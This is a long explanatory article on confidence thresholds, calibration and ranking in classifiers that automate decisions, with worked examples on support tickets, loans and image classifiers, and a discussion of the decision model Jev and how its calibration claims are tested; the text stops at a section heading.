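# Testing the value of calibrated confidence in classifiers that make automated decisions

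## How a confidence score becomes an automated decision

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of options. It might label an email "spam" or "not spam", predict whether a loan applicant will repay or default, or send a customer's message to one of several queues. Most classifiers can also return a number with each answer. Read as a probability, this number is the classifier's confidence, its estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. Companies use it to divide work between software and people.

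Suppose a company uses a classifier to send support tickets to the right queue. It sets a threshold of 0.90, and the software automatically acts on any decision with confidence at or above that threshold. When a customer writes "I was charged twice this month", the classifier picks the billing queue with confidence 0.93, so the ticket goes straight to billing. The next customer wants money back for a parcel that arrived broken, which could be a matter for billing or for shipping. The classifier picks shipping with confidence 0.62, so the software sends the ticket to an employee, who reads it and chooses the queue. The software accepted the first decision and referred the second case, meaning that it withheld the classifier's decision and passed the case to a person. Other systems may refer cases to a slower and better model. (Technical papers say "reject" for "refer".) Commercial products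 already work this way. UiPath's *Selecting label confidence thresholds*, part of the guide to a product that labels incoming customer messages, describes the threshold as the score at or above which a bot acts.

### Ten invented tickets

The table lists ten made-up tickets in order of confidence. The two right-hand columns show the result if the company sets its threshold at a given row's confidence and so accepts that ticket and every ticket above it.

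| Ticket | Confidence | Chosen queue | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.96 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.85 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.81 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.62 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

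Coverage is the share of all cases that the software accepts. Selective accuracy is the share of accepted decisions that are right, and selective risk is the share that are wrong. With the threshold at 0.90, the software handles five of the ten tickets alone and gets four of them right, so coverage is 50%, selective accuracy is 80% and selective risk is 20%. With the threshold at 0.80, it handles two more tickets alone and gets both right, so coverage rises to 70% and selective risk falls to 14%.

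The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves over its whole range. Researchers often summarize it as a single area (AURC or AUGRC). Although each step down the table admits a less certain decision, the curve here jumps about instead of climbing steadily, because ticket 4 is a confident mistake and ten tickets are too few to dilute it. With thousands of cases the curve is smoother, but a few confident mistakes still have a large effect at the low-coverage end, where the software accepts few other decisions.

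Ranking, or discrimination, is how well confidence puts correct decisions above wrong ones. The table has seven correct decisions and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs of a correct and a wrong decision. In 16 of those pairs, the correct decision has the higher confidence. The ratio, 0.76, is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive case (here, a correct decision) scores above a randomly drawn negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect order. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. If the company halved every confidence in the table, the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve would not change, but a threshold of 0.90 would then accept no decisions.

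### Calibration and its error

Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's stated confidence and how often its decisions at that confidence are correct. Among all decisions given 0.70, for example, about 70% should be correct. A classifier is overconfident if it is right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident if it is right more often. A calibrated classifier can still fail to rank correct decisions above incorrect ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of a spam filter that returns 0.6 for every email in a stream where 60% are spam. The filter is perfectly calibrated but useless for dividing the work, because any threshold accepts either all of its decisions or none.

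The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the decisions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

In this formula, n(b) is the number of decisions in bin b, N is the total number of decisions, acc(b) is the share of decisions in the bin that are right, and conf(b) is the mean confidence of all decisions in the bin. The bin from 0.90 to 1.00 holds tickets 1 to 5. Their mean confidence is 0.942 and four of the five are right, so the gap is |0.80 − 0.942| = 0.142. The bin holds half of all tickets, so it adds 0.5 × 0.142 = 0.071 to the total.

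With the other four bins, each 0.1 wide, the ECE is 0.27, which is high. About three fifths of that error comes from three bins that contain one ticket each, where accuracy can only be 0% or 100%. If all ten tickets are put in one bin, the ECE falls to 0.12, because tickets where confidence was too low offset tickets where it was too high. An ECE therefore means little without the number of cases and the choice of bins.

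The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger examined in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). It divides the classifier's raw scores by a single number, fitted on labelled cases, before converting them into probabilities. A number above 1 lowers the confidences without changing which option the classifier chooses. The method needs few labels; *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026) describes a tool, AnyJev, that applies it with 100 to 500 labelled cases.

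### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose that a correct automated decision earns 1, a referral earns 0 and an error costs k, which is called the cost ratio. Setting the referral at 0 loses no generality, because the other two outcomes can be measured relative to it. For example, if, compared with a referral, a correctly routed ticket saves the support desk €2 of an employee's time and a misrouted one leaves it €8 worse off, then k is 4.

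If a decision has probability p of being right, accepting it earns 1 with probability p and loses k with probability 1 − p. Accepting is worthwhile when the expected result is no worse than that of a referral:

p − k(1 − p) ≥ 0

p(1 + k) ≥ k

p ≥ k / (1 + k)

The threshold is 4/5, or 0.80, for k = 4 and 9/10, or 0.90, for k = 9. With k = 4 and a confidence of 0.80, the expected gain of 0.8 equals the expected loss of 4 × 0.2.

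By the same formula, a company that picks a threshold t by feel has implicitly chosen a cost ratio of t/(1 − t). Nyckel's *Tuning Confidence Thresholds*, a vendor's guide, suggests starting at 0.85 for routing support tickets, 0.90 for content moderation and 0.95 for medical triage. Those thresholds are optimal at cost ratios of about 5.7, 9 and 19. A ratio of 19 seems low if the error is an emergency that nobody looks at, which is a reason to estimate the costs first and derive the threshold from them.

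The derivation treats p as the true probability that the decision is right, but the software has only the stated confidence. With k = 9 and the threshold at 0.90, the confidences of the five accepted tickets among the ten imply a total gain of 2.1. Four of those decisions were right and one was wrong, so the actual total is 4 − 9 = −5. Five tickets are too few to judge a classifier, but the same arithmetic applies to five thousand. If decisions given a confidence of 0.94 are right 80% of the time, they lose money on average at k = 9.

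*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) credits the rule to Chow, who in 1970 proposed assigning one loss to an error and another to declining to answer. The best strategy is then to decline whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining. The formula above follows if an error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of 1/(1 + k). Accepting is then right when 1 − p is below 1/(1 + k), or equivalently when p is above k/(1 + k). At equality, both choices have the same expected loss.

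Prices are not always available. An error may harm a patient while a referral takes up a doctor's time, and no common unit exists for the two. Later work therefore turned to the trade-off itself. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" for classification with a reject option and placed the exchange of coverage for accuracy, which they called the risk-coverage trade-off, at its centre. Two aims are now standard:

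- the least selective risk at a given coverage, for a company that must automate, say, half its tickets because it lacks the staff to read more;
- the most coverage at a given selective risk, for a company that can tolerate a certain error rate and wants to automate as much as that allows.

On the ten tickets, a company that must automate at least half does best with a threshold of 0.81, which gives 70% coverage and a risk of 14%. A company that can tolerate a risk of at most 10% can automate only the first three tickets, which gives 30% coverage.

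Franc and colleagues proved that Chow's cost rule, a target risk and a target coverage all lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to choose the best option for each case, accept cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off, and refer those above it. Cases exactly on the cut-off may have to be decided at random. Once the cut-off is known, any score that ranks cases correctly by expected loss is enough to carry out the strategy. Under the cost rule, the cut-off follows from the costs alone. For a target risk or coverage, it depends on the whole distribution of cases, which nobody knows exactly, so practitioners estimate the cut-off from a sample. For a target risk, they normally also need validation labels, which are the correct answers for a sample of cases.

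Calibrated confidence would remove much of that work. The company could compute k/(1 + k) and start automating without labelling anything. It could also forecast its selective risk, since the average of 1 − p over the accepted tickets would match the share of errors among them. For tickets 1 to 5, that forecast is about 6%, but the actual error rate is 20%. The benefit depends on how hard labels are to get and how close the classifier is to being calibrated.

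### Jev and its maker's claim

A new product has made these old ideas topical. In September 2026 TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model offered as a source of calibrated decisions for software. According to *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026), the former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida founded the company with Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng. Jev is a decision model, which means it returns probabilities over fixed options and writes no text. TypeSafe calls it a "System One model", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking.

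A developer sends Jev a "state", meaning the text or data to judge, and one or more questions. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three types of question. A Choice question asks for one option from a list, a Score question asks for a rating on a rubric, and both return probabilities and a separate confidence value. A Noul question asks whether a statement is true and returns one number between 0 and 1. Taken at face value, a Noul of 0.08 is a "no" with confidence 0.92.

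Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* describes a typical use. A program sends Jev a customer's card transactions and latest message to determine whether the customer wants a refund. If the answer is yes with confidence above, say, 85%, the program moves on to the question of which form of refund the customer prefers. The developer sets the 85% threshold, and Jev does not control what the program does next. PromptQL's *How Does Jev Handle Governance and Human Review?* reports that TypeSafe suggests starting with automatic action above 0.9 and human review below 0.5. An automatic-action threshold of 0.9 is right for a cost ratio of 9, and a business whose errors cost more or less should adjust it.

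*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) bases TypeSafe's case for the product on the claim that a language model which gets a task right 95% of the time cannot automate that task unless it signals which cases belong to the other 5%. This is too strong as a general claim. If a correct decision gains 1 and an error loses k, accepting every decision gains an average of 0.95 − 0.05k per case. That is positive whenever k is below 19, as it must be for plenty of ticket routing. The argument is stronger when errors do more harm. At k = 50, accepting everything loses 1.55 per case, while a model that flagged exactly its mistakes would still gain 0.95.

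Flagging the mistakes, however, depends on how the confidence scores rank predictions. Almeida's definition of "calibrated", "higher confidence means higher accuracy", also describes ranking. A classifier whose confidences were all half what they should be would meet that definition. The same post also promises "epistemically honest probabilities", which is closer to calibration in the strict sense. The two promises need different tests, and a customer who wants to set a threshold from costs alone needs the stronger promise, honest probabilities, to hold.

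TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of the first 28 papers on such models, reports that the company has not published the reward, the training data or the architecture. Rewarding calibration is possible in principle. Two of the open models in the review are trained partly with a Brier term, a penalty equal to the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Roitman calculates that for an event with a true probability of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25, so the true probability has the lowest penalty. Training with this term therefore encourages calibration, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished model will be calibrated on a new task.

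TypeSafe's public evidence does not settle the matter either. Tang and Zheng note that the company reports no results on public benchmarks and instead compares Jev with the average answer of two leading language models. This comparison measures agreement with those models, and correctness only indirectly. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study that used Jev to code police reports of car crashes, notes that the documentation describes the probabilities as "optimized against outcomes" but gives no precision or bounds for them.

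The 28 independent papers that Tang and Zheng cover all appeared between 19 and 24 September. Tang and Zheng trace reject options, temperature scaling and the practice of passing hard cases to a stronger model to work that predates Jev, so the quality of the confidence scores needs testing more than the method does. They also ask where the low-confidence cases go. If a person takes them, an evaluation should report calibration on fresh data and a budget for human review. If a stronger model takes them, the fair comparison is with a cheap text-generating model in the same position. Many of the early studies do not report where these cases go. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) aimed to provide what its authors believed to be the first systematic evaluation on public benchmarks. In October, *TypedBench* (2026) still maintained that existing evaluations did not directly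 test the calibration claim, and *Jev-IDS* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, warned that a probability in the right format is not automatically calibrated.

In a small test published on a company blog, *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), Jev assigned messages from a public dataset to 77 customer intents. Answers with confidence 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, and answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 44% of the time. Fitting a temperature on only 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third. One dataset and one model version cannot support a general conclusion, but the results show how miscalibrated scores can lose money under the cost rule. A confidence of 1.0 clears the threshold at any cost ratio, yet these decisions lose money on average once an error costs more than 39 times what a correct decision earns. When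 an error costs as much as a correct decision earns, the threshold is 0.50, so the software accepts every answer between 0.6 and 0.7 and loses money on them on average.

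## Setting a loan threshold: what calibration adds to ranking

A bank that uses a model to approve loans faces the same kind of decision as the support desk. The model estimates each applicant's probability of default, and the bank must choose a cutoff above which it rejects applicants. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a 2026 post from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses this case to separate the value of calibration from that of ranking.

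### The bank's cutoff

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank €1,000 and a default costs it €4,000. Lending to an applicant with default probability p then earns, on average,

1,000 × (1 − p) − 4,000 × p = 1,000 − 5,000p euros,

so the bank should lend when p is below 0.20. This is the cost rule with k = 4, since a default probability of 0.20 means a confidence of 0.80 that the applicant will repay. If the model is calibrated, the bank can forecast its profit before any loan falls due, by adding up 1,000 − 5,000p over the applicants it would accept.

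The table below divides 1,000 invented applicants into five groups of 200. Three models rank the groups in the same order but give them different default probabilities.

| Group | Actual default rate | Calibrated model | Model that overstates default | Model that understates default | Profit from lending to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | €150,000 |
| B | 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.05 | €100,000 |
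| C | 15% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.08 | €50,000 |
| D | 30% | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.18 | −€100,000 |
| E | 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −€300,000 |

If the bank has no outcome data and applies the cutoff of 0.20 to each model, it gets these results:

| Model | Groups that get loans | Forecast profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | A, B, C | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Overstates default | A, B | €120,000 | €250,000 |
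| Understates default | A, B, C, D | €460,000 | €200,000 |

A bank turns away good customers when its model overstates the risk of default. When the model understates that risk, the bank lends to people who lose it money, even though the forecast looks more favorable. In the post's interactive version of the problem, readers can move a cutoff and see both errors.

Suppose the bank also has the outcomes of a large sample of similar loans. It can compute the actual profit at every cutoff and choose the most profitable one. The best cutoff is anywhere between 0.26 and 0.46 for the model that overstates default risk, and anywhere between 0.08 and 0.18 for the model that understates it. The bank then earns €300,000 with any of the three models, so calibration makes no difference to profit.

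The most the bank can earn depends on how well the model ranks applicants. A model that gave every applicant the average default rate, 0.22, would be no more useful than the spam filter that returns 0.6 for every email, because the bank would lend to nobody and earn nothing.

### One classifier, several sets of confidences

The post repeats the argument for accepting and referring, using an image classifier that classifies half of its images correctly. Only the classifier's confidences change from row to row.

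| Stated confidence | Accuracy at that confidence | How the user picks the threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every image | 50% | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.6 for half, 0.4 for half | 60% and 40% | 0.5 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.8 for half, 0.2 for half | 80% and 20% | 0.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.9 for half, 0.7 for half | 80% and 20% | 0.8, fitted on labels | 50% | 80% |
| 0.9 for half, 0.7 for half | 80% and 20% | trusts the confidences to meet an 80% target | 100% | 50% |

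The models in the top three rows are all perfectly calibrated, but their selective accuracy ranges from 50% to 80% because their confidences separate right from wrong decisions to different degrees. The model that gives 0.9 and 0.7 is overconfident on both halves, but it separates the images exactly as well as the model that gives 0.8 and 0.2, so a user with labels gets the same result from both.

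The overconfident model's average confidence over all images is (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.80. Without labels, a user who wants 80% of the accepted decisions to be right therefore concludes that the software can accept everything, and half of the decisions are wrong. A user who instead required a confidence of 0.80 for each decision would accept only the better half and meet the target by luck.

The cost of overconfidence also depends on the cost ratio k. Under the rule p ≥ k/(1 + k), the software wrongly accepts the worse half when the threshold is above 0.2 and at most 0.7 (k between 0.25 and about 2.3). It wrongly accepts the better half when the threshold is above 0.8 and at most 0.9 (k between 4 and 9). For k between about 2.3 and 4, the software makes the right choice for both halves despite an ECE of 0.30.

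Research papers often blur the distinction between ranking and calibration. The post's main example is the opening of the 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, which motivates calibration with a diagnostic network that should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. The network needs good ranking to hand over the right patients, while calibration lets the hospital set the confidence threshold without labels. The post attributes the confusion partly to the move to classifiers with many classes. Earlier work mostly predicted a single yes-or-no event, so the usual accuracy and AUROC figures already covered ranking. When researchers changed the event to "the prediction is correct", they kept reporting the classifier's accuracy but had no routine measure of how well confidence identified its errors.

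### Why rescaling leaves the best selection unchanged

The loan models and the image confidences are examples of a general result. Let s(x) be the confidence in the decision on case x, and let f be any strictly increasing function. Suppose a second system makes the same decisions but reports f(s(x)) as its confidence. Then, on any finite set of cases, the two systems can accept exactly the same sets of decisions.

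1. Take any threshold t for the original system. Because f is strictly increasing, s(x) ≥ t holds exactly when f(s(x)) ≥ f(t). The rescaled system with threshold f(t) therefore accepts the same decisions.
2. Take any threshold u for the rescaled system, and let m be the lowest original confidence among the decisions it accepts. Every accepted decision has s(x) ≥ m. Conversely, if s(x) ≥ m, then f(s(x)) ≥ f(m) ≥ u, so the rescaled system accepts x. The original system with threshold m therefore accepts the same decisions. If the rescaled system accepts nothing, a threshold above every original confidence does the same.

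Coverage, selective accuracy and total gain at any cost ratio depend only on which decisions the software accepts and whether they are right. The two systems therefore have the same risk-coverage curve and the same best result on each measure.

The result also holds when a tester chooses the thresholds on a separate validation sample. If the tester tries each confidence in that sample as a threshold and keeps the best, they will pick the confidence of the same validation case for both systems, so both systems will accept the same test cases.

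So a test that fits each system's threshold on plentiful labels cannot show the value of calibration. If one system beats another in such a test, it makes better decisions or ranks its decisions better. Benchmark designers can check this by entering a copy of one system with rescaled confidences, which should tie with the original. The proof requires the same rescaling function f for all cases. If a model is overconfident on one task and underconfident on another, correcting both changes the order of the pooled decisions, which can make a threshold shared between the tasks work better.

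### Recalibration and the gap to an ideal selector

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compared real classifiers with an ideal selector that accepts every correct decision before any wrong one. For a classifier with overall accuracy a, the ideal selective accuracy is 100% up to coverage a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. In the example of the ten support tickets, seven decisions were right, so an ideal selector would reach 100% selective accuracy at 70% coverage. The actual figure was 86%, which is 14 percentage points lower.

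Rabanser and Papernot proved an upper bound on this gap with five parts: cases that nobody could predict from the input, weaknesses of the classifier, ranking errors, noise from a finite sample, and a remainder for imperfect training and changed data. The parts interact, since a larger network often improves both accuracy and ranking, so the bound cannot be used to divide the gap exactly among its causes. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores does not change which cases are accepted at each coverage, so it leaves the whole gap unchanged.

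Some common recalibration methods can change the order of cases. Histogram binning gives all scores in a range the same value, which removes the order among those cases and can make the ranking worse. Temperature scaling can reorder cases when there are more than two options. In an example from the paper, one case has a confidence of 0.576, with two other options scoring equally far below the chosen one. Another has a confidence of 0.512, with one option scoring close to the chosen one and the other far below it. At a temperature of 3, the confidences become 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses the order. Such swaps require finely matched scores, so Rabanser and Papernot expected them to have little effect.

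Their experiments agreed. They trained three image networks of increasing size on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and averaged the results over five runs. Temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because averaging reorders the cases. In a smaller trial on multiple-choice questions with Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, temperature scaling again improved calibration but not selection, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both.

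Another experiment by Rabanser and Papernot shows that the ordinary confidences left out useful information. They trained a small network to predict, from the image classifier's internal features, whether each decision was wrong. On CIFAR-100, the network predicted errors much better than the classifier's own confidence did, with or without temperature scaling. It added little information to the ensemble's confidence.

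Multicalibration, a stricter kind of calibration, does constrain ranking. It requires the stated probabilities to match outcomes within many subgroups as well as overall. The image model that assigns 0.5 confidence to everything passes the ordinary test but fails on the half where the classifier is 80% accurate. Rabanser and Papernot used earlier theory to show that if no predictor in a suitably rich class can forecast a model's errors much better than the model's own confidence does, the model's ranking error must be small. The claim that calibration and ranking are independent therefore applies to calibration over the whole population, which is what an ordinary ECE measures.

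*Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) changes the goal of selection to calibrated confidence among the accepted cases. Its method refers cases where the confidence is unreliable. A separate network learns which cases to refer, using artificially altered training data to prepare it for unfamiliar inputs. The system may accept a prediction with confidence 0.6 if that figure is trustworthy and refer one with confidence 0.95 if it is not. This suits a user who needs the probability itself, such as a doctor weighing a patient's risk of lung cancer, one of the tasks used to test the method. Because the method does not aim for the highest accuracy among accepted cases, a risk-coverage curve is the wrong way to judge it.

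### Calibration in place of labels

The argument against calibration depends on having enough labels to fit a threshold, and the bank may not have them. A loan can take years to default, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

Labels are also expensive when there are many questions. To check that accepted decisions are 95% accurate, give or take two percentage points, a company needs about 460 labelled decisions. With 200 questions, each with its own threshold, it needs more than 90,000. A developer who writes a new question for a decision model and puts it to use the same day has no labelled decisions for it. If decisions made with 0.90 confidence were correct 90% of the time on every question, and other confidence levels were equally reliable, the company would need labels only for spot checks.

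Changing costs alone are a weaker argument for calibration, because a bank that kept its labelled sample can choose a new cutoff from the same data if the cost of a default rises. The argument is stronger when several users share a model. A lender, an insurer and a landlord may all use the same default probabilities with different costs, and none of them may have outcome data. The provider cannot fit their thresholds because it does not know their costs, but it can calibrate the probabilities once on its own labels. Each user can then set its own threshold at k/(1 + k).

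Calibration moves the need for labels from the user at the time of use to the provider during development. As ICLR Blogposts points out, somebody must have outcomes to calibrate a model or even to measure its calibration. A model may also lose its calibration over time. Google PAIR's *Are Model Predictions Probabilities?* gives the example of a rain forecast that loses its calibration when rain becomes less frequent. A threshold fitted on old labels can go wrong for the same reason. The case for calibration is therefore strongest for new questions, where calibration is also hardest to verify. A company that trusts a 0.90 on an untested question is assuming that calibration carries over from other questions, so a convincing experiment has to test the model on questions that weren't used to calibrate it.

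Jessica Hullman notes on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University that treating calibrated predictions as true is the best policy only for a decision maker who knows nothing else about the case. That is true of software that compares a confidence with a threshold, but a loan officer who has met the applicant knows more and may do better by departing from the model's number. Hullman adds that calibration does not measure how good any individual decision is, which matters when a doctor or bank has to justify one decision to a patient, a customer or a court.

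### Measuring miscalibration by what it costs

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster serving several users whose costs are unknown. Each user trusts the forecasts and takes the action that would be best if they were true. A user's regret is how much better that user would have done if the forecaster had stated the base rate every time. The U-calibration error is the largest regret of any possible user whose payoffs stay within fixed bounds.

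One of their examples shows that forecasts with a better average score can lead to worse decisions. Half of the events happen, and the forecaster always says 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. The average Brier penalty is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 0.5. A user can bet on or against each event. A bet on the event wins 0.9 if it happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, and a bet against it has the opposite payoffs, so the user should bet on any event with a probability of at least 0.1. With a constant forecast of 0.5, the user always bets on the event and earns 0.40 per round on average. Following the forecasts of 0 and 1 earns only 0.30.

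If recalibration changes the forecasts from 0 to 0.2 and from 1 to 0.8, their order stays the same, but both are now above 0.1. The user then always bets on the event and earns 0.40 again. This user gains 0.10 per round from the change, while a user with even stakes gains nothing, because they would place the same bets before and after.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, no user's average regret exceeds four times the ECE, computed for each exact forecast value without bins. This guarantee is modest because regret here compares the forecasts only with the base rate. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who says 0.25 for events that never happen and 0.75 for events that always do. The U-calibration error is zero, since every user does at least as well with the forecasts as with the base rate. But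 a user who needs a probability of 0.9 before acting would never act, and would miss events that were certain to happen.

Hu and Wu therefore compare the forecasts with a recalibrated version. For a given decision task, they calculate how much the user's average payoff would rise if the true frequency replaced each stated probability. The largest rise over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1 is the calibration decision loss, or CDL. It is zero only for perfectly calibrated forecasts. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) explains the link to decisions through swap regret, the amount a user could have gained in hindsight by choosing a different action for a given forecast value. Forecasts are calibrated exactly when no user who trusts them has any swap regret.

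The ECE is only a loose guide to this loss. In Hu and Wu's main example, half of the forecasts are 0.4 for events that happen 20% of the time, and half are 0.6 for events that happen 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.2, but a user with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of the threshold as the true frequency. A user with a threshold of 0.7 would wrongly decline to act whenever the forecast is 0.6. Hu and Wu proved that the CDL lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. With an ECE of 0.2, the worst-case loss can therefore be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.40.

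A company that knows its costs can calculate the loss for its own task instead of relying on the worst case. In the loan example, recalibration would raise the bank's profit by €50 per applicant for the model that overstates default and by €100 for the model that understates it. If a default cost €8,000 instead of €4,000, the cutoff would fall to 0.11 and the gains would be €20 and €70. The first model has an ECE of 0.11 and the second has an ECE of 0.09, so at either default cost the bank loses more from miscalibration in the model with the lower ECE.

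## Image classifiers: scoring one threshold or all of them

The bank's loss from miscalibration depended on its threshold. The threshold matters just as much when comparing two perfectly calibrated systems. Suppose two such systems, A and B, classify the same 1,000 photographs, and each is right on 800. System A assigns a confidence of 0.96 to 500 decisions and 0.64 to the other 500. System B assigns 0.99 to 200 decisions, 0.85 to 600 and 0.46 to the remaining 200.

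The table shows what each system earns when the user sets the threshold from the cost ratio, at k/(1 + k):

| k | Threshold | A accepts | A earns | B accepts | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 500 (20 wrong) | 440 | 800 (92 wrong) | 524 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 500 (20 wrong) | 400 | 800 (92 wrong) | 340 |
| 30 | 0.97 | none | 0 | 200 (2 wrong) | 138 |

The ranking of the two systems reverses twice as k increases. At k = 2 and k = 4, System B accepts 300 more decisions than System A, of which 228 are right and 72 are wrong. The penalty for those 72 errors is 144 at k = 2, which leaves a net gain from the extra decisions, and 288 at k = 4, which leaves a net loss. At k = 30, even the better half of A's decisions has too high an error rate to accept, at 4%, while B still has 200 decisions that are safe enough to accept.

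The lead changes at thresholds of 0.76 and 0.94, so A would score higher in a benchmark run only at 0.90 but lower in one run only at 0.95. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a study of uncertainty in classifiers, describes a similar reversal in one of its experiments, where a method led at coverages of 50% to 70% but fell behind at 80%.

### Other faults of single-threshold results

The same threshold of 0.90 accepts half of A's decisions and a fifth of B's. That difference is part of what the benchmark should measure for users who set thresholds from costs and have no labels, but it is irrelevant to which system ranks its decisions better.

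Choosing the threshold on the test data makes the result look better than it is. For example, a classifier could be right 90% of the time but have random numbers for confidences. If a correct decision gains 1 and an error loses k = 9, its expected gain is zero at every threshold. But a tester who sorts ten test cases by confidence and keeps the threshold with the highest total gain will report a gain of 5.9 on average, or 0.59 per case. The best choice is to stop just before the first error, because the error loses 9 and at most nine correct decisions can follow it. On average, 5.9 correct decisions come before that point. With 1,000 test cases, the false gain shrinks to roughly 0.07 per case, which could still change the outcome of a close comparison.

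The remedy is to set the threshold on one set of labels and score it on another. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, sets a threshold for each of several target risks and then reports the actual risk and coverage on held-out data. Reporting both also keeps readers from overlooking a difference in coverage when they compare two systems. At a threshold of 0.80, 96% of A's accepted decisions are right, compared with 88.5% of B's, but B automates 300 more cases and earns more at k = 2.

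At equal coverage, the two classifiers' selective risks are at least comparable. If the user picks at random among decisions with the same confidence, the selective risk is 4% for A and 9.4% for B at 50% coverage, and 16% for A and 11.5% for B at 80% coverage.

Even at a fixed coverage, selective accuracy may not show whether a system fails because of its answers or its confidence scores. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested eight small language models on diagnosing diseases from patients' clinical findings. On ultra-rare diseases, the best model put the right diagnosis first in only 4.6% of cases. Even if its confidence scores ranked its answers perfectly, its selective accuracy at 10% coverage could therefore be at most 46%. A benchmark that required 50% at that coverage would fail all eight models, however good their confidence scores were.

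### Requirements for a metric over all thresholds

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, accept single thresholds for judging one application, where a hospital has already decided how much risk it will tolerate. For developing and comparing methods they want a metric that covers every threshold, much as the AUROC does in ordinary classification. They set five requirements:

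- The metric responds both to how many errors the classifier makes and to how well its confidence ranks them.
- If one of those two improves while the other stays the same, the metric improves. They call this monotonicity.
- The ranking part has a plain meaning, like that of the AUROC.
- The metric works with any confidence score, including one that is not a probability or that comes from a separate model.
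- The metric works with any measure of error, so that a tester can, for example, give rare classes more weight.

The AUROC for separating correct from wrong decisions fails the first requirement, because a classifier that is right on 60% of cases can have the same AUROC as one that is right on 99%. The Brier penalty fails the fourth because it needs probabilities, and the second because recalibrating the confidences can change it without improving the decisions or their order. The requirements therefore rule out any metric that is sensitive to calibration. This is reasonable for a metric of selection, but it seriously limits anyone testing a claim about calibration.

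Traub and colleagues mainly criticize AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, which was the most common metric in the field. AURC averages selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases, over all coverages. Selective risk suits a patient whose scan the software has already accepted. Traub and colleagues object to averaging it over thresholds, where nobody yet knows which cases the software will accept. They prefer generalized risk, the chance that a case is both accepted and wrong. It equals accepted errors divided by all cases, or selective risk multiplied by coverage. AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage.

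AUGRC depends on only two properties of a system, its accuracy a and its AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The second term is the lowest AUGRC that a classifier of that accuracy can reach, and the first is the amount that imperfect ranking adds. AUGRC is 0 if every decision is correct and 0.5 if every decision is wrong. Traub and colleagues equate it with the probability that, of two cases drawn at random, either both are misclassified or only the one with the higher confidence is. By their own formula, AUGRC is half that probability.

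Generalized risk also determines a system's financial gain at a given coverage and cost ratio k. If a system accepts a share c of all cases and a share g of all cases are accepted errors, its gain per case is (c − g) − kg, or c − (1 + k)g. At the same coverage and cost ratio, the system with the lower generalized risk therefore gains more, by 1 + k times the difference in risk. Averaged over all coverages, the gain is ½ − (1 + k) × AUGRC, so the system with the lower AUGRC has the higher average gain at any cost ratio. AURC has no such relation to gain, because a selective risk of 10% means few errors at low coverage and many at high coverage.

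### Five cases by hand

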